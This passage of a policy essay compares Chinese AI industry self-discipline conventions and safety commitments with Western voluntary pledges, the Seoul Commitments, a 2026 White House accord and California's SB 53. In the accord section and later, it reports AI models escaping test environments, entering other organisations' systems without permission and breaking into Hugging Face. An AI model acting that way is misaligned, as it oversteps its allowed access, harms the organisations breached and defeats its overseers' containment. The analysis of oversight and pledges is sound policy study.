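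AIIA's draft cites no foreign source. It most closely resembles the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group of the European Commission published on 8 April 2019, less than eight weeks earlier. Articles 5 to 9 of the draft cover six of the seven requirements in the European guidelines (human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability, and diversity and fairness), and Article 2 covers the seventh, well-being. Article 4's wording on aggravating or causing dangers also resembles the European principle that AI systems should neither cause nor exacerbate harm.

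CAICT was certainly reading European texts that spring. Tai and Webster (2019) report in *DigiChina Digest* that the institute published a 71-page guide to the EU's data protection regulation two days before AIIA released its draft. CAICT had worked on the guide with the online retailer JD.com and the American law firm Covington & Burling.

Even so, direct borrowing is not established. The Beijing researchers found that privacy, security, transparency, accountability and fairness recurred throughout the proposals they had collected. Any committee writing AI principles in 2019 would probably have arrived at those headings, even without the European guidelines. The resemblance in Article 4 is stronger evidence of borrowing because it is more specific, but it is limited to a single clause. The European text was probably one source among several.

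Whatever the exact source, AIIA put principles common around the world into a Chinese legal and institutional form. Human dignity and explainability came from the international discussion of AI ethics, while the term "self-discipline" in the title, the promise to obey state provisions and the issuing body's power to interpret the text came from the ISC's conventions.

A small change in translation would have made the expert committee's principles seem closer to international policy to foreign readers than to Chinese readers. The Chinese text, in DigiChina's translation, aims at economically, socially and ecologically sustainable development. The English version published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) refers instead to the UN's sustainable development goals.

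### A second convention, on recommendation algorithms

The first well-documented promise about recommendation algorithms came from ByteDance, after regulators acted against two of its apps. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company's news app Toutiao simply matched users with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes what followed. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked the idea within days. In September 2017 its website ran three articles against recommendation algorithms, and the last called on companies to exercise self-discipline and on the government to improve its rules. In April 2018 CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. Zhang publicly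 apologised and pledged to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

Early in 2019 CAC asked AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led it, together with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) and the detection of illegal content. It held workshops with academics and the large platforms.

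The committee drafted a separate convention for recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommending news and financial products. By 2020 AIIA was offering an official evaluation and certificate based on the news requirements. A company could show the certificate to government buyers and learn from the evaluation what regulators were likely to want, though the certificate did not give it full legal protection. Regulators could also learn more from a certificate than from a signature on a convention, because someone had examined the product.

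Unlike this second convention, the May 2019 draft never mentions recommendation algorithms or promises users a choice. It is unclear which companies, if any, signed the second convention.

Facial recognition is less well documented. Yin Qi, chief executive of the facial recognition company Megvii, said in July 2020 that there were no industry standards or laws when the company brought the technology to finance five years earlier, so it developed the business and its governance together. According to the magazine Xinmin Weekly (2020), he called unresolved ethical and legal conflicts "time bombs" that could destroy a company. Megvii had set up an internal AI governance committee in 2019. The committee answered to the company, so it was not part of the practice of signing conventions, but a similar worry about regulators and the public motivated it. AIIA and CAICT offered certification for facial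 recognition turnstiles, as they did for recommendation systems.

### Did AIIA's work become law?

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that AIIA's involvement has historically come before Chinese regulation. He writes that AIIA working groups made recommendations and created a self-discipline convention in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations formed the foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, later AIIA texts may also be an early sign of binding law.

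AIIA's two conventions came well before China's regulations on algorithms and deep synthesis. CAC published its draft algorithm regulation on 27 August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022. The deep synthesis regulation, which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content, took effect on 10 January 2023. Determining whether the regulations drew on the conventions requires comparing their clauses.

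| Clause in the regulations | Closest passage in AIIA's conventions | Other known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Users can turn recommendations off | Users' right to choose, in the algorithm convention | CAC's draft data rules of 28 May 2019, with an opt-out |
| Promoted content must fit "mainstream value orientations" | Positive online culture, in the algorithm convention | The press campaign against Toutiao; CAC's content rules of December 2019 |
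| Companies must have a system of ethics review | Article 10 of the May 2019 draft | Guidelines of September 2021 from nine state and Party bodies |
| Users can demand an explanation of decisions with a major effect on them | Article 6 of the May 2019 draft, in general terms | The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 |
| No monopolistic or unfair use of algorithms | Article 12 of the May 2019 draft, on platform monopolies | SAMR, which joined as co-issuer of the final version |
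| Fair pay and rest for workers whom algorithms schedule | None | A magazine article of September 2020 on delivery riders |
| Companies must register influential algorithms | None | A law professor's proposal of 2016; possibly New York City's directory |
| Labels on AI-generated content | None | CAC's audiovisual rules of November 2019 |

Three of the eight clauses have no counterpart in either convention. The other five do, but each has another plausible source, usually one closer to the regulation in wording or date. One example is the opt-out. Tai and Webster report that CAC's draft data rules of 28 May 2019 already required companies to label targeted content and let users decline it. AIIA's general draft, published three days later, contains neither requirement.

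Similar wording can also serve different aims. Under Article 5 of the May 2019 draft, humans should be able to take over an AI system to prevent loss of control. The algorithm regulation also requires manual intervention, but in lists of top searches and hot topics, so that staff can promote approved content. CAC's 2021 draft of the regulation banned biased user tags, which was consistent with AIIA's Article 9 on discrimination, but DigiChina's comparison of the two versions shows that regulators dropped the ban.

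The claim is weakest on deepfakes. AIIA's committee started collecting examples of the technology in January 2020, after CAC had already issued rules in 2019 that banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on deceptive audio and video. CAC issued those rules within months of a public outcry over Zao, a face-swapping app released in August 2019. DigiChina notes that the ban on algorithmic fake news in the 2022 algorithm regulation parallels an article in the 2019 rules.

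Tencent influenced the deepfake rules more clearly than the alliance did. In May 2020 its research institute proposed replacing the term "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", which sounded less sinister and also covered legitimate uses. According to Sheehan, the new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before. In January 2022 CAC used it in the title of the draft regulation. This success may have worked against Tencent, since the broader term brought AI-written text and image editing under rules that had started with face swaps. How the term reached the drafters is unknown, but it is far easier to trace to Tencent than any rule is to AIIA's conventions, whose promises many other bodies were making at the time.

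Advisers who had helped draft the algorithm regulation told Sheehan that the article on delivery riders and the anger it caused had led to the clause on workers. Another expert pointed CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms that its agencies use. Sheehan reports nobody crediting AIIA's conventions with a similar influence. But he did not see all of the drafting, and CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, so an adviser from CAICT could easily have contributed without appearing in his account.

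The text of the two regulations doesn't settle whether they drew on an industry convention. The algorithm regulation names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its basis and does not mention a convention. But Chinese regulations cite higher law as their basis, so the drafters would probably have left out a convention even if they had worked from one. Non-binding documents can be more explicit about their sources. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms for AI and wrote in the first sentence that they refine and implement the principles of June 2019. Nothing that explicit connects AIIA's work to the two regulations.

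The best argument for Singer's view is that CAC commissioned the committee. CAC's staff had little technical expertise, and the workshops let them learn about the systems and try out possible rules. Sheehan describes the committee's conventions, standards and certificates together as a rough sketch of where the rules on recommendation algorithms were headed. All three promises in the algorithm convention, on user data, choice and positive content, have counterparts in binding rules.

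This makes it likely that the committee helped CAC prepare, but a commission can also explain the resemblance without any borrowing. CAC had disciplined Toutiao in 2018 and wanted control over what algorithms promoted. If it told the committee so, the convention would resemble the later regulation even if CAC never consulted it when drafting. "Foundation" is therefore too strong a word in the case of recommendation algorithms, and little evidence supports it in the case of deepfakes. There is no good evidence that the general AI convention of May 2019 was a source of either regulation.

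### Promises that did not become rules

The parts of the May 2019 draft closest to AI safety had the least influence on the two regulations. Neither adopted human takeover to prevent loss of control or research on the risks of future AI, and neither required the insurance that Article 8 had suggested. CAICT still supported work on these subjects, and a white paper it co-wrote in July 2021, which CSET has translated, recommended commercial AI insurance, more legislation on trustworthy AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence. But CAC, which drafted the regulations, was mainly concerned with online content. A forecast of the next four years of Chinese AI law based on the 2019 draft would have included rules on robustness and missed the algorithm registry, which Sheehan considers the most consequential feature of both regulations.

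Companies kept making promises about algorithms after the rules took effect. The 2022 regulation had banned unreasonable price discrimination, yet in May 2026 the travel platform Qunar pledged to curb algorithmic price discrimination against repeat customers. According to TechNode, it did so in the same CAC campaign as Trip.com, in which platforms also made 63 improvements to their algorithms. The ISC had published a group standard on managing recommendation algorithms in November 2025. The pledge and the standard help officials apply existing rules, so they cannot have been trial runs for those rules.

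Generative AI left less time for an industry convention to precede regulation. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis regulation, and by July 2023 the regulators had issued interim rules for generative AI. Officials then began to accept a company's registration only once they were satisfied that its model was safe enough, which made registration close to a licence. In October 2023 a state standards body published draft tests for these models. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive questions had to be acceptable. Unlike AIIA's 2019 draft, which contained no numbers, these tests set thresholds that a company could fail to meet.

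In September 2023, AIIA founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee to support policymaking and work on AI risks. Its head, Shi Lin of CAICT, had also led the earlier committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2023 the new committee previewed a framework for managing AI risks, a year before AIIA published the AI Safety Commitments.

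## Safety pledges by Western AI companies, 2023 to 2026

By the time AIIA's new committee previewed its risk framework in December 2023, several American companies had made public promises about AI safety. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model before its release, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies signed over the next year. The promises were openly meant to fill a gap in the law until regulation covered much the same ground.

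### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One sentence repeats all eight promises of 2023. The new part consists of three outcomes, divided into eight numbered paragraphs. Companies promise to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models (Outcome 1, paragraphs I to V), to be accountable for doing so (Outcome 2, paragraph VI), and to be suitably open about it to outsiders, including governments (Outcome 3, paragraphs VII and VIII).

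| Paragraph | What a company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Whether to assess them before and during training, and whether to use outside evaluations |
| II | To set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, explain them and monitor how close a model is | Where the thresholds lie, and how much say its home government has |
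| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To follow set procedures if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign responsibility and resources inside the company | How much is sufficient |
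| VII | To report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and share more with governments | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Whether they take part at all |

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework should set out the company's thresholds and procedures.

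Suppose a company decides that its model must not give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. To make this testable, it decides that testers using the model should be able to complete no more than 20 per cent of a set of planning tasks. Without safeguards, they complete 35 per cent. If filters reduce this to 10 per cent, the company may release the model. If testers then find a simple way around the filters and complete 30 per cent, the company must fix the filters or hold the model back, however much it has spent on training.

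The company could also raise its limit to 40 per cent and release the model with no filters. The Seoul text allows approaches to change as the science develops, provided the company publicly explains why. The promise in paragraph IV therefore binds a company only as far as it is reluctant to be seen loosening its own rules. An insincere company can easily sign and choose thresholds it never expects to reach, but it then has to publish them. Readers can compare those thresholds with its rivals' and learn more about the company's intentions than they could from its signature alone.

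The definition of frontier AI creates another loophole, because the commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this exempts a company whose best model is a few months behind the leaders, even if that model is dangerous.

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. "Western" is a loose label for this list, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and Zhipu is Chinese.

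The UK government's official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. They were the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. The French summit opened three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to write a framework unless they had already started.

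### Promises kept and broken

When the companies signed in Seoul, there was already reason to doubt that they would keep their pledges. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide that access. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this record, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

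The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies. All twelve are among the twenty signatories, so by that count 60 per cent had kept the promise. The count is a poor measure of quality, however, because a framework with vague thresholds counts the same as one with strict tests.

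*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric based on the eight 2023 commitments to score the sixteen signatories' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of them scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

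The researchers scored disclosure, so a company that received a zero here may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. But the public cannot see undisclosed measures any more than the researchers can, so a promise kept in secret gives it no more assurance than a broken one.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade companies on 33 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The indicators cover safety in general, including matters on which companies had made no pledges. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D. These grades depend more on judgement than the rubric scores do. Both studies, however, found wide differences between companies that had signed the same texts,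 so a signature on a Western pledge is also a poor guide to what a company does.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI, since Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term that day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, with one page for signatures.

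The companies promise four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
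2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

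The third layer goes further than the Seoul Commitments, which let companies decide whether to involve outside evaluators. In other ways the accord is weaker. The auditor only has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so controls intended only to record break-ins after the fact could pass. The accord has no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. The auditor reports to the board, and the company does not have to publish the results.

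According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, because better models would make such incidents more serious.

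The accord has no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that his AI task force met all six signatories in early December and set a deadline for the external auditor. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dates will at least let outsiders see whether the companies have carried out the third layer on time.

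Chinese state media described the accord in terms also used for Chinese industry pledges. The headline of China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) calls it a "self-discipline agreement" (自律协议), and the report translates "Joint Commitment" as 联合承诺, using the same word for commitment (*chengnuo*) as the 2024 AI Safety Commitments. It also mentions that the accord is voluntary and lists no penalties. However, the headline doesn't use *gongyue*, the word for a convention, and 自律 is an ordinary translation of the "self-policing" that Trump had praised. The wording shows that the Chinese vocabulary of self-discipline fits the accord naturally, but not that Chinese editors thought the Americans had adopted a Chinese practice.

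### Governments as organisers

Governments arranged all of these pledges. The White House announced the promises of 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced those made in Seoul. In 2026 the president signed the accord himself. Another pledge that year, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, came even more clearly from the state. Trump announced it in his State of the Union address as a way to keep data centres from raising household electricity bills. The companies signed it the following week, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

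This resembles the Chinese market regulator's meeting with 34 platforms in April 2021. In both countries, officials called companies in, the companies signed promises, and officials followed up with deadlines. The two cases differed in what could happen to a company that refused. The Chinese regulator had fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan three days before its meeting. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle" AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

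The threat of state regulation, or the shadow of hierarchy, therefore explains the accord poorly if that threat had to come from the Trump administration. Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive", was not much of a threat either. The companies may have been thinking of a later Congress or president, since the text allows that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". They may also have wanted to calm the public after the hacking incidents. The accord also helped Trump by giving him an answer to people who wanted regulation.

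The signatories' remarks were less deferential than typical *biaotai*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the accord only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks instead presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A company that publicly calls a pledge insufficient is at least not signing merely to agree with the government. However, Anthropic had its own reason to attend, because Trump's supporters had been attacking Amodei.

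France organised the next pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the pledge promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted firmer outside scrutiny at the White House six weeks earlier, so it is unlikely that they stayed out because they objected to such scrutiny in itself. They may have seen little to gain from a French text that their own government had not signed, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American, signed it anyway.

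### What can give a pledge force

The usual penalty for breaking a Western pledge is bad publicity. This works only if outsiders can find out what a company did, and paragraph VII of the Seoul Commitments lets companies withhold details when publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information. Someone also has to check whether companies kept their pledges. Politico checked the Bletchley promises and Wang and colleagues checked those of 2023, but neither could force a company to comply.

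Consumer-protection law can go further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, can act against a company that deceives its customers, and a false statement about safety may count as deception. A specific claim, such as having hired an independent auditor by a certain date, is much easier to disprove than a promise of "robust" controls. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is difficult if they chose a chatbot for its price or abilities, and it would have to be willing to act. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which Duball calls a notable omission.

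Private lawsuits do not have to rely on a pledge. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lawyers filed a class action in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. If the suit succeeds, OpenAI will have to pay for breaking a statute, regardless of what it pledged in Seoul or at the White House.

Legislation is the most reliable way to make a pledge binding. Computer Weekly reported that when the companies signed in Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed their promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. California passed such a measure in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to report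 critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

In the act's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. These findings are better evidence of a pledge turning into law than anything that links AIIA's 2019 conventions to the Chinese rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

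SB 53 still leaves the most important choice, where to set the thresholds, to the companies. A developer may loosen its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the company in the earlier example could still raise its limit from 20 to 40 per cent. But a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework now risks a penalty, whereas under the Seoul Commitments it risked only embarrassment.

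## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. Seven months later, it signed a second set of promises in China with sixteen other Chinese companies. The English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has a preamble, six commitments and a list of the signatories' legal names.

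### How the document came about

AIIA published the commitments, but its secretariat, CAICT, wrote them. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the institute researched and drafted the text, then released it through the alliance. CAICT's announcement of a revised version in July 2025 describes Yu Xiaohui as both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. The preamble uses "we" for the companies, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the wording.

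In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals about once every five years. The plenum grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that the official English text used the word "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security".

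It did not specify which risks the oversight should cover. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Then, in the *People's Daily*, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology". A ministry's research institute could take these statements as an instruction to act on AI safety, with plenty of freedom to choose what to do.

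In the same month as the commitments, CAICT published *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks. It argued that industry norms, guidelines and tools can respond faster than laws, which take a long time to write and often lag behind technology, and that AI products cross borders more easily than regulators can. The report cites the plenum but doesn't mention the AI Safety Commitments, and the commitments don't mention the plenum. The link between the plenum and the commitments is therefore plausible but circumstantial.

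Foreign governments had also sought promises from Chinese companies. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they considered Chinese participation critical. Singer does not name the companies and thinks those that stayed out did not necessarily lack interest. Chinese developers knew before December what kind of promise foreign governments wanted from them.

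CAICT also knew about the Western commitments, since its risk report describes the earlier White House promises and the Seoul Commitments, including Seoul's thresholds and promise to stop. So if the Chinese text lacks something that the Western texts have, the omission was not due to ignorance.

The next summit was due in Paris in February 2025, and China was preparing to present its own AI safety body there. In the second half of 2024, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the country's AI safety institute, according to Singer and colleagues. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, that its members present abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. A list of seventeen companies that had promised to develop AI safely would have been useful in Paris, both to China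 and to an institute that wanted a place in the new network. CAICT therefore had a motive to publish in December, though nobody has documented that it acted on it.

### The six commitments

In Commitment I, companies promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety and to set up teams that assess risks throughout a system's life. They also promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take "appropriate" measures when they release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The Chinese for "realistic" was probably 符合实际需求 ("fitting actual needs"), because the 2025 revision uses that phrase and its English version is nearly identical here. The needs could be those of users, regulators or the company's own business. The promise to set up teams is firmer, because a company without one has to hire people, and outsiders could check this if the company published their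 names.

Under Commitment II, companies are to have specialists red-team a model before they release or update it. This is demanding if it applies to every small update. Tests of large models should give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment clearly covers a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but it covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon only if read broadly, because the text does not mention weapons or any other severe threat.

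CAICT had already launched a safety benchmark through AIIA in April 2024, with more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 templates for tricking a model into a harmful answer. Concordia AI found that AIIA's benchmarks mostly dealt with objectionable content, but this one also had questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model showed hostility to humanity. Companies that promised to test their models were potential users of the benchmark, so CAICT had its own interest in this commitment.

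Commitments III and IV deal with more ordinary computer security. Under the third, companies promise to encrypt operational data, keep a model from passing one user's files to another, and guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model learns errors. Under the fourth, they promise to regularly attack their own hardware and software to find weaknesses, and to prepare a response plan that assigns responsibilities and provides for improvements after an incident. They also promise to "report" any vulnerabilities they find, but the text does not name a recipient.

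In Commitment V, companies promise to disclose how they manage safety, what a model can do, which fields it suits and what its limits are. They may use the model's documentation or the service agreement to tell the public about risks. Few users read service agreements, so a company could keep this promise without informing many people.

Commitment VI covers research into newer risks. Companies are to examine agents and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots, for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share their findings with the public. This is the closest the text comes to addressing loss of control. Companies do not promise to keep an agent off the market if they find they cannot control it.

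Chinese institutions were writing openly about severe risks at the time. In September 2024 a state standards committee published a framework that discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks. CAICT addressed similar dangers in several reports that autumn and winter. The drafters may have left these risks out of the commitments because the companies would not promise anything about them, or to make the text suit a telecoms operator as well as a model developer.

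### Who signed

The English list of signatories translates some company names literally, which hides several of the best-known ones. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Under their familiar names, the seventeen are:

- large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent
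- start-ups that develop language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- older AI and security companies: 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, Qihoo 360 and SenseTime
- state-owned telecoms operators: China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary)

The text has no clause on parent companies or subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether Volcano Engine's promise also covers models that other parts of ByteDance offer to consumers.

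Most of the leading Chinese developers are on the list, but a few are missing. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the chief executives of four start-ups gave their views on AI safety. Baichuan's chief executive compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. ModelBest's chief executive talked about the risks of running models on robots and users' devices, and Zhipu's noted that the company had signed the commitments in Seoul. Of the four companies, only Zhipu was among the first signatories in December, so a chief executive's statements about the dangers of AI are a poor guide to whether the company signs.

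A missing name does not indicate that a company refused to sign. AIIA has hundreds of members and only seventeen companies signed, so Baichuan and Moonshot were in the majority, and a regulator would have learned little from their absence. AIIA also described the seventeen as the first companies to sign, which left room for others to sign later. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories.

### Three texts compared

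AIIA had already attempted to write AI rules in its 2019 draft convention. The Seoul Commitments are the supposed foreign model for the December 2024 commitments. DigiChina has the draft convention in English, and AGORA has the text of the Seoul Commitments.

| | AIIA draft, 2019 | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and form | "Self-discipline convention"; 18 articles | "Commitments"; three outcomes in eight paragraphs | "Commitments"; preamble and six promises |
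| Stated author | AIIA | None; two governments announced it | The signatories, as "we"; AIIA published it |
| Addressee | Society in general | The public and each company's home government | All stakeholders and "the global community" |
| Testing before release | Risk assessment, with no link to release | Risk assessment before deployment; internal and external red-teaming | Red-teaming before release or update |
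| Thresholds | None | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | "Realistic" baselines |
| Promise to stop | None, but humans can take over a system | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Data and infrastructure security | Against data leaks and tampering | For unreleased model weights | A full commitment on each |
| Open-source models | Encouraged | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures |
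| Transparency | Explainable decisions | A published framework by February 2025; reports on abilities and limits | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Breach | No provision | No provision | No provision |

The difference in the middle of the table matters most for safety. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which set a 20 per cent limit on the test for biological weapons, again finds that testers complete 35 per cent of the tasks, but this time no safeguard helps. If it signed in Seoul, it has promised not to release the model. The Chinese text alone commits it only to run tests, set some baseline, outline how it deals with risks and tell the public about them, so it could do all of that and still release the model.

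A company could use a baseline as a threshold. CAICT's 2026 report uses the term "safety baseline" (安全基线) for OpenAI's rule that only models of medium risk or below may be deployed. But a signatory of the Chinese text can equally set a baseline for how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, and it does not have to explain its choice.

Singer suggests that Chinese drafters avoided red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown had hurt the technology industry. CAICT's risk report only partly fits this explanation. It advises organisations to postpone or cancel deployment if a high-priority risk would do great harm in a particular use and they cannot reduce it soon. In December 2024, then, the institute was willing to recommend stopping a deployment. It may have been unwilling to have seventeen companies publicly promise to do so, because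 a competitor or a foreign journalist could hold them to that promise.

None of the texts includes a penalty, but the Seoul deadline let anyone see which companies were late. Concordia AI notes that the Chinese pledges had no timeline. A company that had done nothing to fulfill them by the end of 2025 would therefore not have missed a deadline.

The English preamble calls self-discipline commitments "key to earning the trust of the global community". In the Chinese version of the 2025 revision, the same sentence mentions only 社会信任, the trust of society. CAICT reused most of the preamble in the revision, so the Chinese original of 2024 probably had the same wording. If so, AIIA was addressing foreigners in English and the Chinese public in Chinese.

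### How much came from Seoul?

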